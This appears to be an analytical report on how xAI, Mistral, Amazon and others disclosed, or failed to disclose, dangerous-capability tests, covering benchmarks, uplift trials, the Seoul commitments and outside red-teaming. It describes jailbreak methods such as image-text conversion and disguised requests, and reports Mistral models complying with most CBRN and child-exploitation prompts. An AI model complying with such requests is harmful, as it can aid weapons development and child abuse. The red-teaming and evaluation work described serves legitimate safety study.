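# Sparse dangerous capability reporting by xAI, Mistral, Amazon and other developers

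## What a dangerous capability report is and who promised one

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each one, called a model card or system card, that describes the model and its test results. For the most capable models, some of those tests examine whether the model could contribute to mass harm, for example by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. A dangerous capability report is a published account of such tests, with methods, results and a conclusion. It is often a chapter of the model card, but many model cards don't have one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish these results regularly, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what the reports should contain.

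Other developers have released widely used models with no such report, or with a late or thin one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July), released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published the card in August. In China, DeepSeek's card for its V3 model had no safety evaluation, and Alibaba's for Qwen-2 had only a cursory one, on requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found both gaps in a survey of what developers disclose. These gaps left people outside the companies with no published evidence either way on whether the models were dangerous.

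### The chain of evidence

A full dangerous capability report starts with a threat scenario, covers several kinds of test, and ends with a release decision. It needs several kinds because no single test can settle whether a model makes a weapon easier to build.

A threat scenario is a concrete account of who might misuse the model, for what, and where they would get stuck without it. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might contribute, or start from something the model can do and ask where it might lead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) splits a biological attack into planning, designing the agent, building it, testing it and releasing it. A scenario explains why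 a given test matters, but it is not evidence of whether the model can do what the scenario describes. Scenarios rest mostly on expert judgement because there are few past cases to learn from.

Automated tests, or benchmarks, give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers. They are easy to repeat and let readers compare one model with another. A low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one, though. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score on their test probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps a weapon requires. Newer tests narrow that gap by giving models tasks instead of questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has AI agents design DNA fragments, get orders past DNA suppliers' screening, and program a laboratory robot. The leading models match or beat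 human experts at these tasks, though all of them are done on a computer.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model in conversation. They can rephrase, follow up, and notice promising partial answers that would be marked wrong against an answer key. Success shows that the model can give such help, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because another team with more time might have succeeded. Some exercises add a comparison group. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one by the research organisation RAND, which found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams that used a language model and those of teams that didn't.

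Uplift studies test most directly whether a model helps people cause harm. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with other tools such as web search, and it is best measured in a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is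 compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

The results for computer-based biology were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. On three of the four test sets that had an expert score, the assisted novices beat the experts. The models often did better still when working alone, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them. This study was smaller, with 57 people, and some earlier trials had only eight or ten. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore means little until the reader knows the task, the model and the number of participants. Both trials also used models from 2025, so a null result from them can't rule out uplift from a model released in late 2026.

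Test results can be compared with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires safeguards or a halt to release. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the wording of OpenAI's threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

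OpenAI compares its models against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Amazon considers whether a model provides material uplift beyond other public research or existing tools, so its baseline rises whenever somebody else releases a stronger model. The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger of a rising baseline "risk creep", because every developer can truthfully report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing. It objects to a fixed baseline because one careful company may hold back while its rivals go ahead. With either baseline, the threshold reflects the developer's own judgment of how much danger is too much, and that judgment may be wrong.

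If a model reaches its threshold, the case for releasing it depends on safeguards: refusal training, system prompts, input filters and monitoring. Safeguard tests measure how many harmful requests get through, but only for the attacks the testers tried.

After the tests, someone has to decide what the results mean. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to tie their overall conclusion to the evidence, name the findings that would overturn it, and describe any notable disagreement over the results. They also ask how long staff had to interpret the results before release, because teams often run these tests under a launch deadline, and a conclusion reached in two days deserves less trust than one that took a month.

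### Five benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question comes with several statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones, so guessing gains few marks. According to Zhang and colleagues, experts who took tests in this format had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use anything except language models and help from colleagues. Expert virologists average 22.1%, so a score of 40%, though it may look low, is nearly double the expert average.

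WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a simpler test, which in its March 2024 version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its makers wanted to publish it, so they removed sensitive material and asked about precursors and neighbouring topics instead. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Scores on the biology questions have levelled off well below 100%. McCaslin and colleagues, citing earlier work, take this as a hint that some questions contain errors. A difference of a few points between two strong models is probably not meaningful.

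BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find a planted mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, while ignoring harmless changes. The model answers in its own words and another model grades the answer, as *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains. The test has 800 cases, and human experts score 38.4%, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Those experts were graduate students, so the human baseline is lower than "expert" suggests. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1%, while four models in the Code World Model comparison, all with downloadable weights, scored between 12.5% and 25%.

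The other two benchmarks measure hacking. *Cybench* (2024) introduced CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. Developers usually report the unguided success rate, meaning the model got no breakdown of the task into steps. CyberGym is larger and closer to real work, drawing on 1,507 actual vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. *CyberGym* (2025) describes a main setting in which the agent gets a description of the flaw and the unrepaired code and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The scoring program checks that the input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found that an agent can pass this check by triggering a different real defect, which still shows hacking ability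 but not quite the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Neither benchmark has a standard expert percentage like the one for VCT, so their scores are harder to interpret.

### Capability and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do with its safeguards off. Safeguard tests measure something else, what the deployed model refuses, and they usually express it as a compliance rate: of the requests that the model ought to refuse, the share it answers. (Some cards call this the response rate or answer rate.)

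xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains both measurements, and they point in opposite directions. xAI put thousands of harmful requests to the model in six languages. The version it sells to software developers had an answer rate of 0.00, and 0.01 when the testers planted a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat refusals, in the system message. With safeguards off, the same version scored 60% on VCT, against 22.1% for expert virologists. (xAI used only the text questions and left out those with images, so the comparison may be slightly uneven.) Had the company published the refusal figures alone, a reader might have taken Grok 4 for a model that knew little about viruses. A compliance rate near zero is compatible with any level of capability.

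Safeguards can also distort the capability test. If a model declines to answer a virology question, it may earn no marks, and a low score then looks like ignorance. Evaluators treat refusals differently. Zhang and colleagues counted them as zero on one long virology task, while *ABC-Bench* left refused samples out. McCaslin and colleagues want each report to list the safeguards that were active and describe how hard the testers tried to get around them. Removing safeguards may itself lower scores. In two of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards outscored the version without, possibly because the retraining that removes refusals also damages the model a little.

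Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish both capability and refusal results because the right release decision depends on the combination. A model that has no dangerous abilities but complies with every request may be safe to release, though its developer should fix the compliance before the next, stronger model. A model with dangerous abilities and firm refusals may be fit for release through the company's own servers, where filters and monitoring stay in place. Bowen and colleagues consider it clearly unsafe to release the same model as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests, but the risk from someone who downloads Beam to misuse it depends on what the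 model can do once the refusals are removed.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced together. Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI and xAI signed, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Amazon's general counsel endorsing transparency about how companies manage the risks of frontier models. Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's safety adviser, said the companies now "agree on basic safety standards".

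The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text held in the policy archive AGORA, commits companies to assess a frontier model's risks before they deploy it. They must also set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. If safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

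The transparency duty is looser. Companies must inform the public about how they carry out these promises, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share whatever they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments. They must also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models. In a more general passage, they commit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations.

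Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a weapons test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. The Seoul text has no such mechanism. It also doesn't require a company to publish test results for each model, or to publish anything by release day. A signatory could release a model with no dangerous capability report and maintain that it had kept its word, though the general promise to report capabilities makes that position awkward to defend. A company that trails the leaders can also argue that the commitments don't apply to its models, because the definition of "frontier AI" covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

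By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published safety frameworks, including Amazon's and xAI's but none from Mistral. METR found that the Amazon and xAI frameworks set conditions for halting deployment but not development, although the Seoul pledge covers both. Disclosure became a legal duty only later and in part, under the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice and US laws such as California's Senate Bill 53.

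### Five questions for any report

A reader can judge most dangerous capability reports, whoever wrote them, with five questions.

1. Did the developer publish it by release? Results that arrive weeks later are no use to people who had to decide in the meantime whether to rely on the model, and nobody can recall open weights.
2. Were safeguards off during the capability tests? If they were on, or the developer doesn't say, a low score may only reflect refusals.
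3. Does the developer state a threshold? Without one, almost any result can pass as acceptable after the fact. The best reports specify which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out.
4. Who did the testing? In-house teams can test the model without safeguards, which outsiders often can't, but they work for the company that wants to launch it.
5. Does the conclusion follow from the results? "Low risk" can be a fair verdict on a model that outscores virologists, provided that the evidence for its safeguards is strong enough to bear the whole weight.

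## 2023 to early 2025: releases with no published risk tests

Mistral AI, a French start-up only a few months old, released its first model in late September 2023 by posting a torrent link on Twitter. Torrents let users pass files directly to one another, so Mistral couldn't have withdrawn the model later. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), compares the model with Meta's Llama 2 on common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics and programming. It has no results on hacking, autonomous operation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

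Outsiders quickly found that the model answered many requests its competitors refused. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions with the model's answers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and explained how to kill one's wife in his list and the site's own tests, but when asked how to beat a wife, it refused and suggested seeing a therapist. Röttger objected most to the silence, telling the site that Mistral "either did not run any safety evals, or decided not to release them" and that if it had meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. Mistral added a notice that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism" only after Röttger had posted examples. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of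 the rival developer Anthropic, similarly complained that he saw no apparent attempt to shape the models for safety (*Import AI 342*, 2023).

All of this concerned what Mistral 7B would refuse. It showed that the model had few safeguards, but not whether it could help anyone build a weapon. The model probably couldn't add much to what people could already do with the largest Llama 2 model, which was available to download and scored 69.9% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 60.1% for Mistral 7B. But that is a guess from general-knowledge scores, and Mistral offered no direct evidence.

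Mistral's technical paper, *Mistral 7B*, followed in October and contained some safety tests, but none of dangerous capabilities. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues gave the chat version a system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content, and it declined all 175 unsafe prompts they tried. The system prompt slightly lowered the model's score on a test of conversation, from 6.84 to 6.58. The researchers also used the model as a content filter, asking it to sort prompts into acceptable and unacceptable, and 99.4% of those it passed as acceptable were. Both safeguards depend on the person running the model to switch them on, so someone who downloads it for a bad purpose can leave them off.

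### Model maker or application builder

Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch defended the missing safeguards as deliberate, telling a conference a week after the release, "It was not a mistake". Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports his reasoning. Mensch saw a model as a tool, almost a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He argued that the best way to make a model safe is to build one that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. In his view, whoever builds the application is therefore responsible for distributing the system safely. He accepted that companies like Mistral have a duty to give developers tools for adding guardrails.

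Mistral AI's founding statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), also argues that public institutions and private companies can audit open models for flaws, but not closed services. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Mensch argued that governments ban malware without regulating the C programming language, and should treat language models the same way (quoted in Willison, 2023).

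His tone hardened in 2024. DT Next's *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US* reports that he dismissed warnings that people could misuse open models, for instance to create weapons, as the work of "a fear-mongering lobby" of large companies that wanted rules to squash their rivals. In May 2024 he told TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models". Mistral signed the Seoul commitments the same month, promising to assess its frontier models for severe risks.

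The comparison with a programming language works for a business that puts Mistral's model into a customer-service chatbot, because that business knows its users and wants the guardrails. It doesn't work for someone who downloads the model to do harm, because the attacker is then also the application builder. Unlike a programming language, a language model may also contain a good deal of knowledge about virology, and a developer can measure how much.

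Open weights let anyone test a model, as Mensch could reply, but only after release, when it is too late to hold the model back. Application builders also need to know which risks to guard against before they start, and the model's developer is in the best position to tell them. Mensch's argument about who should build safeguards defends releasing a model that doesn't refuse requests, but it doesn't justify releasing one without reporting what it can do. Even someone who accepts his division of labour therefore has reason to want test results from the developer.

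### Stronger models from Mistral

Mistral released its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, in the same way in December 2023. According to Gizmodo, the company posted only a torrent link on X (formerly Twitter) over a weekend, then published an explanatory blog post on Monday. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that the model seemingly had "no safety guardrails", VentureBeat reported.

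*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), published in January 2024, tested the model for social bias and nothing else related to safety. Mixtral answered 56.0% of a set of questions about stereotypes correctly, against 51.5% for the largest Llama 2 model. A second test measured how positively it wrote about people of different genders, professions, races, religions and political views. Both are reasonable checks, but neither covers weapons or hacking. Mixtral was also much stronger than its predecessor. The paper ranks the chat version as the best open-weight model as of December 2023, so Mistral could no longer point to a better model that anyone could already download.

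Mistral AI released Mistral Large on 26 February 2024. Its announcement, *Au Large* (2024), ranked the model second only to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API, which lets developers use a model on someone else's servers. The announcement reports scores for reasoning, knowledge, languages, mathematics and programming, but again none for CBRN, cyber or autonomy.

Most customers reached Mistral Large through servers run by Mistral or Microsoft, so the missing results mattered less than they would have for open weights. But Mistral had also become an application builder by launching a chat assistant, le Chat, and it used the model's ability to follow instructions to set up the assistant's moderation. By Mensch's own rule, Mistral was responsible for the assistant's safety. The announcement gives no figures on how well the moderation worked.

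### Amazon's Nova: tests without results

Amazon unveiled its first Nova models in December 2024, at the annual conference of its cloud business, as Built In's *What Is Amazon Nova?* relates. The company did commission tests for CBRN risks. Its technical report and model card, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), describes work by three outside groups. (A copy labelled 2024 has the same safety chapter.)

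For biology, a team at the consultancy Deloitte asked the model 30 questions about knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The team judged the answers for scientific accuracy and usefulness to an attacker, then probed further on the questions where the first answers had contained potentially concerning information. Apparently some had, but Amazon does not report how many or what the team found in the second round.

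The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, used a list of 39 hazardous chemicals, including chemical warfare agents. It also ran 1,810 prompts on the standard hazard ratings of 362 common chemicals, and tested whether someone could get dangerous help in pieces, through separate purchases or remote mixing. Amazon says accuracy on the hazard ratings was consistent between single questions and longer conversations, but gives no figure.

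Nemesys Insights, a firm that studies national security risks, covered radiological and nuclear threats. Eight specialists in two teams spent a six-hour planning cycle on two scenarios. In one, a violent group acquires and uses radioactive cobalt; in the other, it acquires highly enriched uranium and moves it across borders. The firm then ran uplift studies, but Amazon published no results from them.

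Amazon mentions in-house cybersecurity red-teaming but reports no scores. On autonomy, it mentions only a partnership with METR to "enrich" Amazon's objectives for controlling its models.

Amazon gives no thresholds for any of this in the report, doesn't state whether safeguards were off during the CBRN tests, and doesn't connect the findings to the decision to release. It could have published an overall score or a one-sentence verdict from each testing group while revealing little sensitive detail, and it was exact elsewhere, reporting Nova Pro's score on a programming test as 89.0, plus or minus 4.8. Amazon does report using the outside testers' feedback during development, which suggests a more serious effort than anything in Mistral's papers, but this makes little practical difference to a reader trying to judge Nova's risk.

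### xAI's draft framework

xAI announced Grok-1 in November 2023 and released its weights for download in March 2024. Grok-2 followed in August 2024 and Grok-3 in February 2025. The first two came out before the company had published any safety framework. On 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit by which the Seoul signatories had promised to publish one, xAI issued an eight-page draft.

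xAI's draft framework applied only to future models "not currently in development". Grok-3, xAI's strongest model at the time, came out a week later, so it must already have been in development. It therefore had no framework either.

For future models, xAI planned to focus on requests with a real risk of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It intended to run six benchmarks before each public release: VCT, BioLP-bench, the biology and cyber parts of WMDP, Cybench, and ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on repairing faulty laboratory protocols. xAI gave the threshold for each as "X%", with an example in brackets and a reference score alongside.

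| Benchmark | Threshold in the draft | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | X% (e.g. 15%) | 22.1%, expert virologists; 35.4%, best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | X% (e.g. 65%) | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | X% (e.g. 50%) | 79%, human experts |
| BioLP-bench | X% (e.g. 20%) | 38.4%, human experts |
| Cybench | X% (e.g. 30%) | 35%, leading model of 2024 (ten attempts per task) |
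| WMDP-Cyber | X% (e.g. 50%) | 55.3%, GPT-4 |

Every example threshold is lower than the reference score beside it. xAI seems to have meant the thresholds as limits on Grok's performance with its safeguards on, since it wrote that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's performance is within them. As limits on raw ability, they would have ruled out models that other companies were already selling, the best of which scored more than twice the example threshold on VCT. With safeguards on, a model that knows a great deal of virology could pass by refusing to answer. If this reading is right, filling in the placeholders would still not have shown the public what Grok could do with its safeguards off.

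xAI allowed itself to release a model that exceeded one of its thresholds if the expected benefits outweighed the risk. It gave the example of a model that is good at hacking but helps defenders more than attackers. It also said that it "may publish" some information and planned to share benchmark results with "relevant audiences" after major releases, but neither statement commits it to a public report.

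xAI also described its plans for loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human direction, as "not yet fully developed". One proposed measure was MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The example threshold, a lying rate below 50%, seems lenient.

xAI's draft names public tests that outsiders could repeat, which is an advantage over most companies' frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities in general terms. In March 2025, METR compared twelve published frameworks and noted that xAI and the coding start-up Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. METR credited xAI with having capability thresholds, which was generous because the draft's thresholds were only a column of X's. It did not credit the draft with conditions for halting deployment or development, or with a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities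 during testing. Without that commitment, a model may score low only because testers made little effort to draw out its abilities.

On 20 February xAI issued a second version with the same table, placeholders included. The main change was an exception allowing Grok to answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for example by an internet search. There is a fair case for this, because refusing to repeat what a search engine shows protects nobody. But a model can also help by collecting scattered facts and correcting a user's mistakes, which a rule about the availability of each piece of information doesn't cover.

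### Who had published nothing by the deadline

By March 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the summit. METR found frameworks from twelve of them, including xAI's draft. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining six as having published no framework: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

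A company could have a framework and still not have done all it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded on 19 February that most of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short on at least part of the pledge. It named Mistral, xAI and Meta, although METR lists Meta among the twelve companies with a framework.

xAI had also set a deadline of its own. Both versions of the draft promised an update within three months, which The Midas Project counted from 10 February. The date passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported on 14 May. Counting from the second version would have given xAI until 20 May, and it missed that date as well. The final framework appeared in August 2025, the month after xAI released Grok 4.

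## May 2025: outside testers report hazardous outputs from Mistral models

By May 2025 Mistral had not published a safety framework or any test of whether its models could help someone build a weapon. On 8 May an American company, Enkrypt AI, published results from its tests of two Mistral models. The models answered most requests for help with CBRN weapons, and often answered requests for sexual content about children or for help in abusing them. Press coverage led with how the models compared with OpenAI's, as in the Euronews report by Davies (2025), *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*.

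### How Enkrypt AI ran the test

Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral-12b and the larger Pixtral-Large (version 25.02), both of which accept images as well as text. The testers wrote 500 prompts on child sexual exploitation, in four categories: sexual acts involving minors, exploitation material, blackmail and grooming. They wrote another 200 on CBRN weapons. They then converted every prompt into an image-text pair to test whether the models would still recognise a harmful request that wasn't plain text. The models replied in text only.

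People reviewed the replies, apparently with some help from software. They checked replies about child exploitation for implicit compliance, suggestive language and failure to break off the conversation, and replies about CBRN for quality, relevance and whether they might breach policy. Enkrypt AI doesn't report how many reviewers it used, how often they disagreed, or whether any of them knew much about weapons. Its "attack success rate" is the rate at which the models complied with requests designed to get past the safeguards.

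Across the two models, 68% of all prompts and 90% of the CBRN prompts produced harmful content. The text gives no separate figure for child exploitation, but these numbers imply that the models complied with about 59% of those prompts if the 68% covers all 700 prompts, or 46% if it is a simple average of the two subjects.

Enkrypt AI seems to have written the report in a hurry. The methods section lists radiological and nuclear questions, while the results section describes queries on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. One of the two rival models appears as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most pages but as "claude-3-sonnet", an older model, in the summary. These inconsistencies don't overturn a 90% result, but they are a reason not to rely on the more detailed figures.

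### Eighteen times or forty times

Enkrypt AI compared the Pixtral models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in its text it gives the results only as ratios. It reports in the summary that Mistral's models produced 40 times more CBRN content than the rivals, and in the findings that Pixtral-Large was 18 times more vulnerable on CBRN.

If Pixtral complied with 90% of the requests, "18 times" means that the rivals complied with 5%, and "40 times" means that they complied with 2.25%. Out of 200 prompts, that is ten answers in one case and four or five in the other. A difference of five or six answers from GPT-4o or Claude is therefore enough to more than double the ratio, with no change in how Mistral's models behaved.

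Chance alone could move the ratio nearly as far. A measured rate of 5% on 200 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 2.7% to 9%, which would put the ratio anywhere from 33 down to 10. Chance barely affects Pixtral's own rate, which would stay between about 85% and 93%.

The 60-fold figure for child exploitation is even less reliable. Pixtral complied with 46% to 59% of the prompts, so the figure implies that the rivals complied with just under 1%, or four or five out of 500. If they had complied with five more, the ratio would have fallen to 30 or less.

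A ratio also doesn't show how often either model complies. A model that answers 1.8% of dangerous requests is 18 times worse than one that answers 0.1%, though both refuse almost everything. A model that answers 90% is only 1.8 times worse than one that answers half, however alarming both may be. For Pixtral, the 90% figure matters more than the ratio, because someone asking for help in this way would rarely need a second attempt. With a model that complies 5% of the time, the same person would need about twenty attempts on average, if the attempts were independent. That's a real obstacle, though not a large one for anyone who can automate the requests.

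Differences between the services, rather than the models, may also explain some of the gap. Enkrypt AI used Pixtral-Large through Amazon's Bedrock service and Pixtral-12b through Mistral's own platform. It doesn't explain how it accessed the two rival models, or whether any of these services ran filters in front of the model.

### What a 90% compliance rate leaves open

Enkrypt AI says its CBRN test checks whether someone can manipulate a model into producing "graduate level" content, but it reports no measure of whether that content was correct. A confident answer full of chemical errors could count as a successful attack, just as a usable one would. Enkrypt AI rightly blacked out most of the sample answers it printed, so an outside chemist can't check them either. The test also doesn't estimate uplift.

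*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, defines "unsafe" broadly. It sorts unsafe answers into three types, one of which only repeats or paraphrases the harmful content of the question. A model should not give such an answer, but it tells the user nothing new. However, the paper also found that Mistral's model tended towards the worst type, harmful content with no warning or hesitation.

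The lack of an accuracy check hardly affects Enkrypt AI's finding on child exploitation. A sexual description of a child is harmful whether or not it contains any facts, and a predator can use a script without a laboratory. This finding is therefore the more solid of Enkrypt AI's two, even though its ratio is the weaker one.

Enkrypt AI also stood to gain commercially from an alarming result. Its report ends with remedies (continuous red-teaming, guardrails that adapt to context, monitoring) and an advertisement for a platform that detects and removes AI threats. In its press release, *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the company grants that such risks "can be found in any multimodal model" and says it focused on two popular ones from Mistral, without explaining the choice. The company's commercial interest doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a good reason to look for other tests.

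Even on a cautious reading, the result showed that the safeguards on these two models did not hold against this form of attack. That left Mistral with fewer grounds for arguing that the models were safe, and it had offered no evidence that they lacked dangerous knowledge.

### What Mistral and Amazon replied

A Mistral spokesperson told Euronews that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report in detail. The spokesperson also said Mistral was partnering on red-teaming with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. But a Thorn spokesperson told Davies that it was not working with Mistral on any red-teaming at the time, though the two were in discussions. Mistral's quoted reply did not specifically address weapons.

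Mistral had joined Thorn's child-safety initiative the year before. Its published commitments include assessing its own models for their potential to generate child exploitation content, for example through red-teaming or phased release, and putting mitigations in place before hosting them. Pixtral-12b was running on Mistral's platform when Enkrypt AI tested it. It isn't clear from Mistral's statement whether its assessment missed what Enkrypt AI found with 500 prompts, its mitigations were too weak, or it had not carried out one of the two steps.

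Amazon was unusual in that it had commissioned CBRN tests of its own Nova models and now also hosted another developer's models. When it announced that Pixtral-Large was available on Bedrock, it suggested that insurers could use Mistral's models to process millions of financial documents. Its response to the test is available only in paraphrase. According to ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack*, Amazon's cloud division stressed collaboration on safety measures to protect users. This is weak evidence, because the article seems to reproduce a publicist's pitch to editors, including the words "we think your readers will want to know".

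### Other tests of Mistral's models

*AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan AI built with the British government's AI Safety Institute, had already found the same pattern in malicious tasks that take several steps with software tools. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests. Its harm score, which reflects how much of the harmful work a model completes, was 82.2%, the highest of any model that the researchers had not attacked. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%.

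The researchers then applied one simple attack to the models. GPT-4o's harm score rose to 72.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 68.7%. Without an attack, Mistral's model had scored six times as high as Claude did without one, but only 1.2 times as high as Claude did under attack. Mistral's weaker safeguards therefore matter most against people who make no effort to get around them, since Claude was not much better against people who do.

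*AgentHarm* also offers some evidence on whether models remain competent when attacked, which Enkrypt AI left open. Attacked models did the harmful tasks about as well as comparable harmless ones. Claude, for example, scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless set. But these were tasks for software agents, and a good score on them is no evidence of skill in virology.

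In February 2026, Appen, a company that supplies training data and human evaluation to AI developers, published the closest thing to an independent repeat of the Pixtral test. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used 726 prompts on illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, written by 26 professional red-teamers. Weapons of mass destruction were not a category. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written an answer rated it for harm on a five-point scale, for a total of more than 82,000 ratings.

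Pixtral 12B had a compliance rate of 62% and Pixtral Large 55%, the two highest of eight models. GPT-4o was at 19%, GPT-5 at 27%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 19%. The ranking matches Enkrypt AI's, but the ratios are far below 18 and 60. Pixtral Large was about twice as compliant as GPT-5 and about three times as compliant as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Ford and colleagues also wrote their prompts in matched pairs, one as text alone and one as text with an image. Pixtral Large complied with 60% of the text-only prompts and 50% of those with an image, while Pixtral 12B complied with both kinds at nearly equal rates. Enkrypt AI had presented images as the way past the filters, but these models probably had weak refusals in general.

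The Appen paper also gives different figures in its text and appendix for the first four models. In the appendix, Pixtral 12B is about three times as compliant as GPT-4o. In the text, GPT-4o's rates are 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, which makes Pixtral about twelve times as compliant. Pixtral's own average differs by only about five points between the two versions, so most of the change in the ratio comes from GPT-4o's figures. The text and appendix agree for the later four models, so those figures are more reliable.

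Enkrypt AI published another, better study of CBRN in October 2025. Kumar and colleagues tested ten models from five developers on 200 prompts, 50 for each type of weapon, and another 180 from an existing benchmark. They asked each question plainly and then disguised it in two ways. Two raters judged each answer, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Mistral's "mistral-small-latest" complied with between 89% and 96% of the CBRN requests, depending on the form of the attack, while Claude Opus 4 complied with between 2% and 28%. Disguising the requests made little difference to the Mistral model, but most of the others did much worse.

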